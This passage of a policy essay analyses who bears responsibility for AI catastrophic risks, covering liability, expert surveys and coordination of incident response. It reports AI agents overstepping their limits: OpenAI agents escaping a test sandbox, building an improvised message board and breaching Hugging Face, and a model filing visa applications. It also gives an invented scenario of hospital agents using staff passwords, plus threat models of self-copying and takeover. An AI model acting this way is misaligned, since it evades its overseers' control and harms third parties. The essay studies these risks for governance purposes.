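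Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to try harder to evade such limits as their cost rises. A country that adopts them on its own may also fall behind less careful rivals. The researchers therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the gradual loss of human influence.

### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that everyone would lose control. Some people would still own capital, and well-aligned AI could invest it for them, warn them of dangers and represent their political interests. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers and a strong incentive to keep their power. The notes therefore rate a small group gaining extreme power, or misaligned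 AI causing a catastrophe, as about ten times more likely than well-aligned AI leaving everyone powerless.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence, but it doesn't apply to workers who own no shares. Owners may lose influence too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its initial wealth. Property also depends on courts and police, so owners would need the state to keep enforcing their rights.

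According to the notes, people are often selfish and incompetent, and refusing to hand decisions to a better, trustworthy AI could be a grave mistake. That may well be true of many decisions, but it matters whom the AI serves. In the example, a model serving the treasury recommends the power stations, while one serving the citizens might recommend the schools.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that worsens the loss of human influence. People who lose work to machines tend to organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and as American screenwriters did in 2023. Countries also differ. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, so the same loss of influence is unlikely to happen everywhere.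 Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that AI surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective. That would be true only late in the process, because resistance can work while soldiers are human and strikes still cost employers money.

The history of automation also supports the critics. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of the American economy stayed at around 60% for over a century, through electrification and computers. They answer that AI may be the first technology able to do the new jobs that automation creates as well as the old ones, a possibility the historical record neither supports nor rules out. Pensioners also pose a difficulty for the argument, because they do little paid work yet have considerable political power through voting. However, the states they vote in still need the work of younger people.

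If the change is slow, governments might do better to wait until they understand it and can use AI to help. *Position* (2026) argues instead that governments should pass a token tax before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Norway's experience gives this some support. The country was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund.

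## Who is responsible for which step

Nobody in particular is to blame when people lose influence gradually. In the other cases, many parties could be blamed, and people disagree about which of them should have acted, partly because "responsible" can refer to three different duties: preventing harm, disclosing and explaining it, and paying for it.

Different parties can owe these duties. In the hypothetical blackout, the software firm could have prevented the accident by capping disconnections. The grid operators were best placed to report the failure because they would have noticed it first, but they would have needed the developer's help to explain why the model misread the sensors. The developer might also have been the only company in the chain with enough money to compensate many victims.

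A company can fulfil some of the three duties (preventing harm, reporting it and paying for it) and fail in others. Anthropic did not prevent its model from filing 20 visa applications, but it told the State Department and published a report, and there was little damage to pay for. A small DNA seller can check its customers but could never pay for the damage from a pandemic. A law that gives all three duties to one company may therefore require something that company cannot do.

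### Five grounds for choosing someone

People usually assign a duty to whoever caused the danger, controls the step, knows most about it, can act most cheaply or profits from the activity. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi popularized the argument from cost, which is that society spends less in total on accidents and precautions if the law makes whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply pay for them.

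In two of the cases, these grounds make different people responsible. One is an attacker's order for dangerous DNA. The other is the flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices.

| Ground | Dangerous DNA order | Flaw in wolfSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Caused the danger | The attacker, and perhaps a developer whose model helped | The programmers who wrote the faulty code |
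| Controls the step | The DNA seller, who can refuse the order | Device makers and owners, who install the patch |
| Knows most | The developer about the attacker's questions, the seller about the order | Anthropic at first, then the library's maintainers |
| Can act most cheaply | The seller, for about $1 to $14 per new customer | Device makers, if they can send updates automatically |
| Profits | The seller and the developer | Makers of devices that use the library |

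In the DNA case, putting the duty on whoever causes the harm would do little to prevent it, because the law already forbids the attack and the attacker does not care. Control and cost both favour putting the duty on the seller. Sellers could fairly object that AI developers increased the danger and profit from the models. That objection affects who should pay for the checks, not who should carry them out, so a legislature could require sellers to screen orders and charge developers part of the cost.

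In the wolfSSL case, the people who knew about the flaw could not install the patch, and most device owners had never heard of the library. A duty to disclose is useful here because it informs someone who can act on the flaw. Assigning responsibility to whoever caused the flaw would make the programmers pay for every attack, but that might drive people away from maintaining software that others use for free.

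The duty to prevent harm should generally depend on who controls the risk and who can reduce it at the lowest cost, and the duty to disclose the risk on who knows about it. Who caused the harm and who profited matter more for deciding who should pay. If the payer can't prevent the harm, they need some influence over whoever can. For example, a developer that has to pay for harm caused by its customers' carelessness can inspect them, charge them more or refuse to supply them, but only if it can tell which ones are careless.

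Even when all five grounds for responsibility apply to the same party, that party may have no legal duty. In the Hugging Face breach, all five applied mainly to OpenAI, which ran the agents, controlled the test, had seen the warnings, could have stopped the test in June and stood to profit from its models. California still concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

### The problem of many hands

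When many people contribute to a government decision, it can be hard to find an official who is answerable for the result. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this the "problem of many hands" in 1980.

Divided responsibility is easiest to manage inside one organisation. At OpenAI, several groups of staff each saw some of the warning signs before the attack. A court can hold the company liable without deciding which employee was most at fault. But the shareholders then bear the cost and the employees may change nothing, which is a reason to make a named manager sign off on each test.

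When several companies contribute to a harm, courts often ask whether each one's conduct was necessary for it to happen. If the developer, the software firm and the grid operator could each have prevented the blackout alone, all three meet this test. Suppose the victims lost $90 million, each company owes a third, and one is bankrupt. If each company pays only its own share, the victims receive $60 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full $90 million from either solvent company, which can then recover half of it from the other.

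Under international treaties on nuclear accidents, victims' claims go to the operator of the plant, even if a supplier caused the accident. Victims don't have to work out which company in the supply chain was at fault, but suppliers have less reason to be careful unless the operator insists on it.

None of this helps with the 10,000 firms that lawfully replaced their workers, because courts can't identify a responsible firm using their usual test. A government can still address the combined effect, for example through taxes, without deciding who caused it.

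AI agents make responsibility harder to assign because their developers cannot predict exactly what they will do. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", since it seems unfair to blame a manufacturer for behaviour it could neither foresee nor control. His argument is stronger for blame than for the other duties. OpenAI could not have predicted each of its agents' 70,000 messages and files, but it could have foreseen that agents trained to be persistent might try to leave a sandbox. Someone who chooses to run an unpredictable system can reasonably be required to contain it and to pay if it escapes.

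### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues, who work with the research group MIT FutureTech, provide the most systematic evidence about whom experts consider responsible. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing their own goals. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

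The study defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. None fell below 5%. The chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers or states fell from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest drops. But the 7% figure applies only if companies and governments take the precautions, and competition is a main reason they might not.

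On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts typically gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies a 4 or 5 for responsibility. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Users also scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability, and at most 3 for responsibility. The experts rated suppliers of computing power and data among the least vulnerable, typically at 2, and gave them comparatively little responsibility.

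Some of the probability may belong to outcomes much milder than mass death or a breakdown of political order. A loss of $100 billion over five years is only $20 billion a year, and one expert, apparently using the annual figure, wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed it. Another pointed out that if a million programmers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole had gained.

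The figures for separate risks also cannot simply be combined. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

or 85%. If the same few events would cause most of these catastrophes, the chance could be close to 22%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance and warn against inferring it.

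The choice of experts may also have affected the results. Most lived in North America or Europe. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues. In past studies, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Only 4% of the participants worked for leading AI companies and 5% for governments, so the people whom the panel considered most responsible had little influence on its answers.

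Even a perfectly chosen panel could not settle who ought to be responsible. Better evidence could show who is exposed to a danger, but assigning duties also depends on values. Three of the experts, for example, reasoned on different grounds. One compared AI developers to knife makers, who would sell only blunt knives if they had to answer for every stabbing. Another compared regulators to judges, who hold criminals responsible but are not responsible for crime. A third gave deployers the main responsibility for preventing cyberattacks because they run the networks and can repair them.

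MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, defines responsibility as a mixture of obligation to lead, capability to act and causal influence on the harm, so a regulator and a developer might both score 4, the regulator because it ought to act and the developer because it causes the danger. None of the three components is a duty to pay, so the ratings are of little use for deciding liability. They do show that a large group of specialists would reject a policy that left safety mainly to users. The experts agreed much more at the extremes than in the middle. On vulnerability, they reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

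### Duties that follow control

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposes a more practical scheme in its November 2026 report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*. The report would divide duties according to how much control each organisation actually has over a model and its uses, what information it can get, and how well it can respond. Most of the report's writing group came from Chinese institutions, and one of its three co-leads works at the University of Cambridge.

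Under this scheme, developers would keep records of training, testing and releases, and give evaluators the conditions they need to work. Companies that use the models would set permissions, record incidents and report problems to the developers. Governments would define each actor's duties and coordinate the response to major incidents. Members of the public would mainly report what they noticed. The scheme covers prevention and disclosure well, but its priority actions for businesses do not include compensating victims.

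Dividing duties by control and information lets a company reduce its duties by giving up control or not gathering information. A developer that publishes its model's weights can no longer stop misuse, and one that does not monitor its customers knows less about them. A law based on control would have to count the control a developer had before release. The World Internet Conference report partly addresses this problem by proposing that developers release open models in phases, according to each model's capabilities and the danger of misuse.

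The report also examined how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI outside military uses. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions from public evidence up to 31 August 2026 and used the answers to rate each country on 22 capabilities. They counted the top two of five ratings as "relatively stable arrangements":

| Capability | Share of countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
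| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Managing agents' permissions and tracing who is responsible for them | About a third |
| Defining who is responsible for what | About a quarter |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Controlling deployment and reducing risks | About a fifth |

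Governments had thus made more progress in watching for danger than in deciding who must act on it. The ratings measure published arrangements, so a country with good but confidential procedures would score badly, and one whose officials ignore good rules could score too well on some capabilities. The researchers applied EU law to France, Germany and Italy, so a single statute could raise all three ratings. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, and these scored better overall, so a worldwide sample would probably score worse.

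### Control, duty and loss in the eight cases

In the eight cases, the people who control the decisive step often differ from those who have a legal duty and those who would bear the loss:

| Case | Who controls the decisive step | Who has a legal duty | Who would bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | The DNA seller | US grant holders and their suppliers from October 2027, but no general duty for private orders | The public and health services |
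| Cyberattack | Whoever writes or installs the patch | It depends on the country and industry | The attacked organisation and people who rely on it |
| Promise to pause | Anthropic | Nobody had to pause, though some laws require a published framework | The public, if a disaster followed |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI | OpenAI, if a court accepts California's case, but its duty to report is doubtful | Hugging Face and its customers |
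| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Nobody, though a false public promise might break consumer law | People harmed by the companies' models |
| Shared insurer | Developers, and the insurer through its conditions | Nobody has to insure against an AI catastrophe | The insurer up to its limit, then victims and taxpayers |
| Superintelligence treaty | The American and Chinese governments | Nobody today, but member states under the draft | Everyone |
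| Gradual loss of influence | Thousands of employers, officials and voters | Nobody | People who live from their work |

Laws written for AI or synthetic DNA don't fully cover the decisive step in any of these cases. General law on negligence or public nuisance fills some of the gaps, but courts usually apply it after the harm. The cases are not a fair sample, though. People write about dangers that existing rules seem unable to handle, so a developer that obeyed a clear law would not be among them.

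The losses fall mostly on people who control none of the steps, which is consistent with the Delphi ratings. This is normal for dangerous technologies. Airline passengers cannot inspect the engines, and patients cannot test their medicines. Saeri and colleagues note that mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and the public's low tolerance of risk protect people in such industries, but that comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

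Organisations bear more of the loss when they neglect their own defences than when they sell insecure products. A bank that fails to install a patch may lose its own money, so it needs less legal pressure than a maker of cheap cameras whose customers get hacked.

Superintelligence is different again, because the people in control would die along with everyone else. Making them bear the loss would give them little extra reason to be cautious. They lack an assurance that their rivals will stop, and only governments could provide that across borders.

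### Does sharing responsibility weaken it?

If developers, deployers, insurers and regulators are all responsible, each may leave the work to the others. Suppose one inspector catches 90% of dangerous faults. Two such inspectors working independently would catch 99%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and catch 84%, fewer than the single inspector. The second inspector improves safety only if both still catch more than about 68%.

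Saeri and colleagues use the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which many parties share responsibility and none ends up with it. They would leave the main responsibility with governments and developers of general-purpose AI, and have others add to their safeguards without replacing them. They also say competition could weaken both at once, because it gives developers a reason to cut back on safety and to press governments for weaker rules.

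The objection is strongest when several people share responsibility for the same outcome, and much weaker when each answers for a different step. A DNA seller with a duty to check its customers cannot excuse itself by saying that the AI developer should have refused the attacker's questions. The two inspectors would also work harder if each had to sign a separate report and a regulator sometimes planted a fault to see who found it.

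Another problem with dividing the steps is that some will be assigned to nobody. For example, legislators who tried to list every duty in an AI test might not have thought to include watching for an improvised message board. A law can deal with this by giving one party every step it does not assign to anyone else. Within a single model's supply chain, the developer is the natural choice because it is involved from the beginning and knows the model best. Between companies or countries, the duty would have to fall on governments. Governments are also the only candidates in the case of gradual loss of influence, but they may have less reason to accept the duty as they come to depend less on their citizens' work.

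## How separate measures fail together, and what coordination costs

A law could give someone a duty at every step of a risk pathway and still prevent little, because the measures affect one another. The failures in the eight cases are of roughly five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A step nobody covers | Is there a step where nobody has a duty to act? | Britain, the EU and the United States do not yet require every DNA seller to screen private orders |
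| Measures that work against each other | Does strengthening one measure weaken another? | A developer that reports an incident, as the White House demands, gives evidence to people who may sue it |
| A gain offset by behaviour elsewhere | Do people respond to a safer step by taking more risk at another? | In Gan's model, better safety research leads laboratories to speed up, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain |
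| Measures in the wrong order | Would the same measures do more in a different order? | Anthropic paid for a large search for software flaws before maintainers had enough people to repair them |
| A common cause | Could one condition disable several barriers? | One internal service at OpenAI separated the agents from the internet and from each other, and both separations failed when the agents misused it |

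Even a good measure can have side effects that offset some of its benefits. Strict liability would give developers more reason to be careful, but Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it could also curtail open-source AI and push developers into their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for harm others cause with its model may stop publishing the weights. That would make some misuse harder, but it would also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face's staff, who needed an open-weight model to analyse the attack on their company.

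Measures that look unrelated can also fail from a common cause. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both preventing a disaster and recovering from one. If a developer monitors its agents on the same cloud service that hospitals use to restore their records, one failure of that service could disable both the monitoring and the recovery.

Some cases fit this scheme badly. Anthropic's promise to pause failed because its rivals had made no matching promise, so the problem was that too few companies adopted one measure, not that different measures clashed. Almost every step in the gradual loss of human influence is one that nobody covers, so that label is accurate but not useful. The treaty and the shared insurer are only proposals, so their failures are predictions. The Hugging Face breach fits several kinds of failure at once, because nobody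 had a clear duty to report the early warnings and OpenAI vetted Hugging Face as a trusted security user only after the attack.

### Preparing for the day prevention fails

Developers' safety policies mostly describe how to prevent a disaster. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together if one happened anyway. Even prevention that works 99% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of failing at least once over a hundred independent dangerous incidents.

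The policies contain clear triggers, such as a test result that obliges the company to add safeguards, but each company's triggers concern its own decisions, and the policies treat each type of danger separately. Mengesha finds no plan for a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. In such a crisis, the people in charge might be discussing their plans together for the first time. Something like this happened in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact for three days before they realised they were investigating the same attack.

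Companies have little reason to fill this gap, because they would pay for the preparation while the benefits would be spread across society. A published plan also limits what managers can do later, and a trigger that goes off too easily loses the company money and credibility.

Mengesha borrows remedies from three other fields. Nuclear safety has a common vocabulary, the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale of events from 1 to 7, so officials in different countries know what is meant by a level 5 accident, such as Three Mile Island. Public health has deadlines, such as the International Health Regulations' requirement that a government notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak might be an international emergency. In infrastructure protection, the United States gives each sector a lead federal agency, such as the Energy Department for electricity,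 that brings companies together before anything goes wrong.

At OpenAI, a severity scale would have forced someone to decide how serious the message board was, a reporting deadline would have forced them to tell an outsider, and a lead agency could have put the two companies in touch.

They would be harder to set up for AI. A measles outbreak is clearly a health matter, but an incident with a general-purpose model may fall into several categories or none. The older systems also developed over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and Mengesha doubts that there will be as much time with AI. Even the health regulations work less well than they should, because many governments cannot yet do everything they promised.

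Governments have begun working on coordination since the Hugging Face attack, starting slightly before anyone knew who was behind it. In mid-July the White House set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share the software flaws they find and coordinate their responses, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group, which includes developers of open-source models, deals with flaws that AI finds, so it might not discuss an agent that escapes from a test.

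Mengesha still thinks prevention matters most for existential risks. His argument for coordinating responses is strongest for pandemics, cyberattacks and accidents, where a good response can save many lives. It is weakest for a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, which Chin expects would leave little to coordinate.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Mengesha supports his case with experiments that economists designed with climate change in mind. The main one, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), had 500 students play a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number.

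Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150, which they could reach by buying all the cheap chips and 50 expensive ones. Others knew only a range around 150, from which a computer drew the threshold at random after everyone had bought their chips. Before buying, the students each proposed how much the group should buy and made a non-binding pledge of how much they would buy themselves.

The width of the range decides whether a selfish player should buy another expensive chip. The chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95. When the group's total is within the range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one divided by the width:

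- If the range is 10 chips wide, the extra chip saves its buyer €15 / 10 = €1.50 on average, so it is worth buying.
- If the range is 20 chips wide, it saves €15 / 20 = €0.75, so it is not.

The dividing line is a width of 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Behaviour changed on either side of it, much as the theory predicted:

| Threshold | Result in ten groups | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
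|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it, the others none | 18% |

Mengesha writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain, but the experiments support this only for location. In an earlier study of 400 students, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), some groups did not know whether disaster would cost them €10, €20 or something in between. All ten of those groups avoided it. When the location of the threshold was unknown, disaster was certain in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely in the other four.

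For AI, this suggests that developers need to know at what level of capability a model becomes dangerous more than they need to know exactly how bad a catastrophe would be. Today they don't know the level, or even how likely each possible level is. Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that cooperation suffered particularly badly when players didn't know these probabilities. Slightly better tests might not help much. When the range of possible thresholds was narrowed from 100 chips to 20, every group still ended in disaster, and most of the cooperation returned only when the range was narrowed to 10.

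The experiments also cast some doubt on Mengesha's remedy, which is for companies to show each other their plans. He blames the collapse on people's uncertainty about how others will respond. But the students had seen each other's pledges, and most still broke their own when the range of possible thresholds was widest. In the other experiment, early signals of willingness to contribute did help groups. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is very uncertain, countries need some means of enforcement. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Members of the proposed superintelligence treaty would put similar pressure on non-members by refusing to sell them chips.

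The participants were students playing for small sums, and each group played for money only once. Their game also resembles the race between developers more than an emergency. A laboratory in a race can gain by breaking a promise to go slowly. Exchanging plans should work better in an emergency, because a hospital that learns how a developer will respond to a rogue agent benefits from fitting its own plan to the developer's.

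### A registry of response plans

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, each with a specified harm.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan. The plan states what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they have set aside for it.
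3. The authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. The participants rehearse the scenarios, and the panel revises the library after drills and real incidents.

The scenarios might be public, but only the participants and the authority would see the plans. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation, publicly funded computing power or access to government contracts. They might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if their own trigger went off and they did nothing.

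Here is an invented scenario. Agents built on a developer's model handle the drug orders for a network of thirty hospitals, using computers rented from a cloud firm. One night, some of the agents start using staff passwords to enter other systems. The four parties have filed these plans:

| Who | What would make them act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its monitoring confirms that agents are exceeding their permissions | Tell the cloud firm and shut down every copy of the model within an hour |
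| Cloud firm | The developer confirms an incident | Erase the affected machines at once |
| Hospital network | Drug orders stop | Switch to paper orders, which takes four hours |
| Regulator | Someone reports an incident | Collect the agents' activity records and warn other hospitals within a day |

Each plan is sensible by itself, but together they would leave the hospitals unable to order drugs for four hours. Nobody has agreed to warn the hospitals, so they would start switching to paper only when the orders stopped. The cloud firm would erase the records that the regulator wants to collect. The regulator might not ask for them, because it is waiting for a report that nobody has promised to send.

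The authority therefore asks for three changes. The developer will call the hospitals and the regulator within 15 minutes of confirming the incident. The cloud firm will copy the machines before erasing them. The hospitals will keep order forms and an up-to-date printout of prescriptions on every ward, which cuts the switch to paper from four hours to one. If the developer shuts the model down after an hour, the hospitals are now without a system for only 15 minutes. The developer could close that gap by waiting longer, but this would give the agents more time to break into other systems.

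A drill might also show, for example, that the developer has only a general email address for the hospitals, like the public inbox to which OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare breach.

The registry would be much less likely to find a common cause that no scenario mentions. If the developer's monitoring and the hospitals' telephones both depend on the cloud firm, all four plans could fail in a scenario that begins with the cloud firm going offline. Mengesha acknowledges that the panel may choose the wrong scenarios, that participants may feel safer than they are, and that some will file plans they can't or won't carry out. The bond also gives companies a reason to file vague triggers, because a company loses money if it ignores its trigger. Reviewers would therefore have to mark down vague triggers and have enough technical knowledge to recognise them.

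Mengesha thinks a useful first version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. That requires little enough to be worth trying with one hospital network before anyone passes a law. The bonds and rewards would take longer to set up, but the experiments suggest they would matter more where a participant could gain by breaking a commitment.

### The case against one coordinator

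Putting one body in charge of separate plans can help resolve conflicts between them, but the most obvious drawback is delay. The White House took fifteen months longer than planned to replace its rules on DNA screening, and scientists had to wait for one office to finish. A central body also needs expertise in many fields. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, raised this concern about the Super Intelligence Force in early October.

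A single body is also easier to lobby, because a company that wants a weaker standard has to persuade one regulator instead of ten, and that regulator may depend on the company for technical knowledge. Mengesha worries about this even for his registry, where companies could press the panel to leave out embarrassing scenarios. He also expects the opposite danger, that officials would add scenarios to enlarge their own powers. With ten regulators, each may be easier to influence because it is smaller, but a company that captures one still has to deal with the other nine.

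The last objection is that a central body's mistakes apply everywhere. Suppose ten countries need a safety rule, and whoever writes a rule has a 10% chance of getting it badly wrong. If one body writes the rule for all ten, there is a 10% chance that they all have a bad rule. If each country writes its own and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten rules are bad is one in ten billion, and countries with bad rules can copy their neighbours.

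This argument reverses when one bad rule anywhere is enough to endanger everyone. The chance that at least one of the ten countries gets its rule wrong is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or 65%, compared with 10% for the central body. Separate authorities are therefore better for dangers that stay where they start, such as a faulty hospital system. They are worse for an engineered pandemic or a superintelligence, if a single careless country could cause one.

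The best-known evidence for separate authorities comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who called systems with many overlapping centres of decision "polycentric". *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), her Nobel lecture in economics, draws on large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world. These studies challenge the presumption that governments always organise and protect such resources better than the people who use them. In laboratory games about a shared resource, talking alone led players to take less and earn more, although standard theory predicted that it would change nothing.

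Ostrom and her colleagues also studied police departments across the United States. They found that small departments with close ties to their communities were effective at keeping the public safe, which challenged the popular view that cities should merge them into large ones. But later research found that community policing was generally ineffective once it had spread widely. *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system* (Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili, 2015) attributes this to federal, state and local agencies acting strategically towards one another. Overlapping authorities can undermine each other's work, much as liability and incident reporting do in the White House case.

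Ostrom's evidence applies to some AI dangers better than to others. Farmers who share a canal usually know each other, can see who takes too much water and will meet again next season. DNA sellers with a common protocol, or hospitals in one region, are in a fairly similar position. AI developers, however, can't easily see what their rivals are training, and most of the people a catastrophe would harm live far from the laboratories. These differences may also explain why talking helped Ostrom's players but did not keep the students who faced an unknown threshold from failing.

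Mengesha is closer to Ostrom than to the supporters of a world authority. He considers binding global coordination unrealistic while states distrust each other, and would begin with national registries, agreements between two countries, or groups of companies. These would need compatible, but not identical, procedures so that they could be joined later.

### Sharing, agreeing and commanding

People use "coordination" for at least three different things. They may share information, agree on procedures, or put one body in charge. Each can repair different failures:

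| Failure | Sharing information | Agreeing procedures | One body in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step nobody covers | Can reveal it | Can give it to someone willing | Can give it to someone unwilling |
| Measures that work against each other | Can reveal the conflict | Can settle it if both sides are free to change | Can settle it when the law itself causes the conflict |
| A gain offset elsewhere | Does little by itself, and may speed up a race | Works if everyone keeps to the agreement | Can bind everyone within its territory |
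| Measures in the wrong order | Lets people time their own work better | Is usually enough | Can hold back a release until others are ready |
| A common cause | Can reveal a shared supplier or weakness | Can require separate suppliers | Can remove it, but may become one |

Sharing information is the least burdensome of the three, but a report may help an attacker, a competitor or a plaintiff, so companies want to control who reads it. They may need legal protection even to collect the information, because defensive monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules, as The Express Tribune notes. Sharing also fixes nothing unless someone acts on the information. OpenAI's staff, for example, had information about the message board for weeks.

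Agreed procedures would have helped most in the cases where the parties wanted the same result. Anthropic and the maintainers of open-source software both wanted flaws repaired, and could have agreed in advance on how many reports a project could handle each month. Procedures take time to negotiate and rehearse, and following an outdated one can be worse than improvising. They also depend on everyone's continued consent, so an agreement to slow down is fragile when each developer gains by leaving it.

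Only a body with authority can deal with someone who refuses to cooperate, such as a DNA seller that will not screen its orders or a laboratory that will not slow down. An existing body could have this authority, and different bodies could handle different dangers. Congress could require DNA screening without creating an AI agency, and only Congress could give developers who report incidents full protection from private lawsuits. For superintelligence, the authority would have to reach across borders. The draft treaty gives the United States and China each a veto over inspections of its own territory, a concession meant to win their consent.
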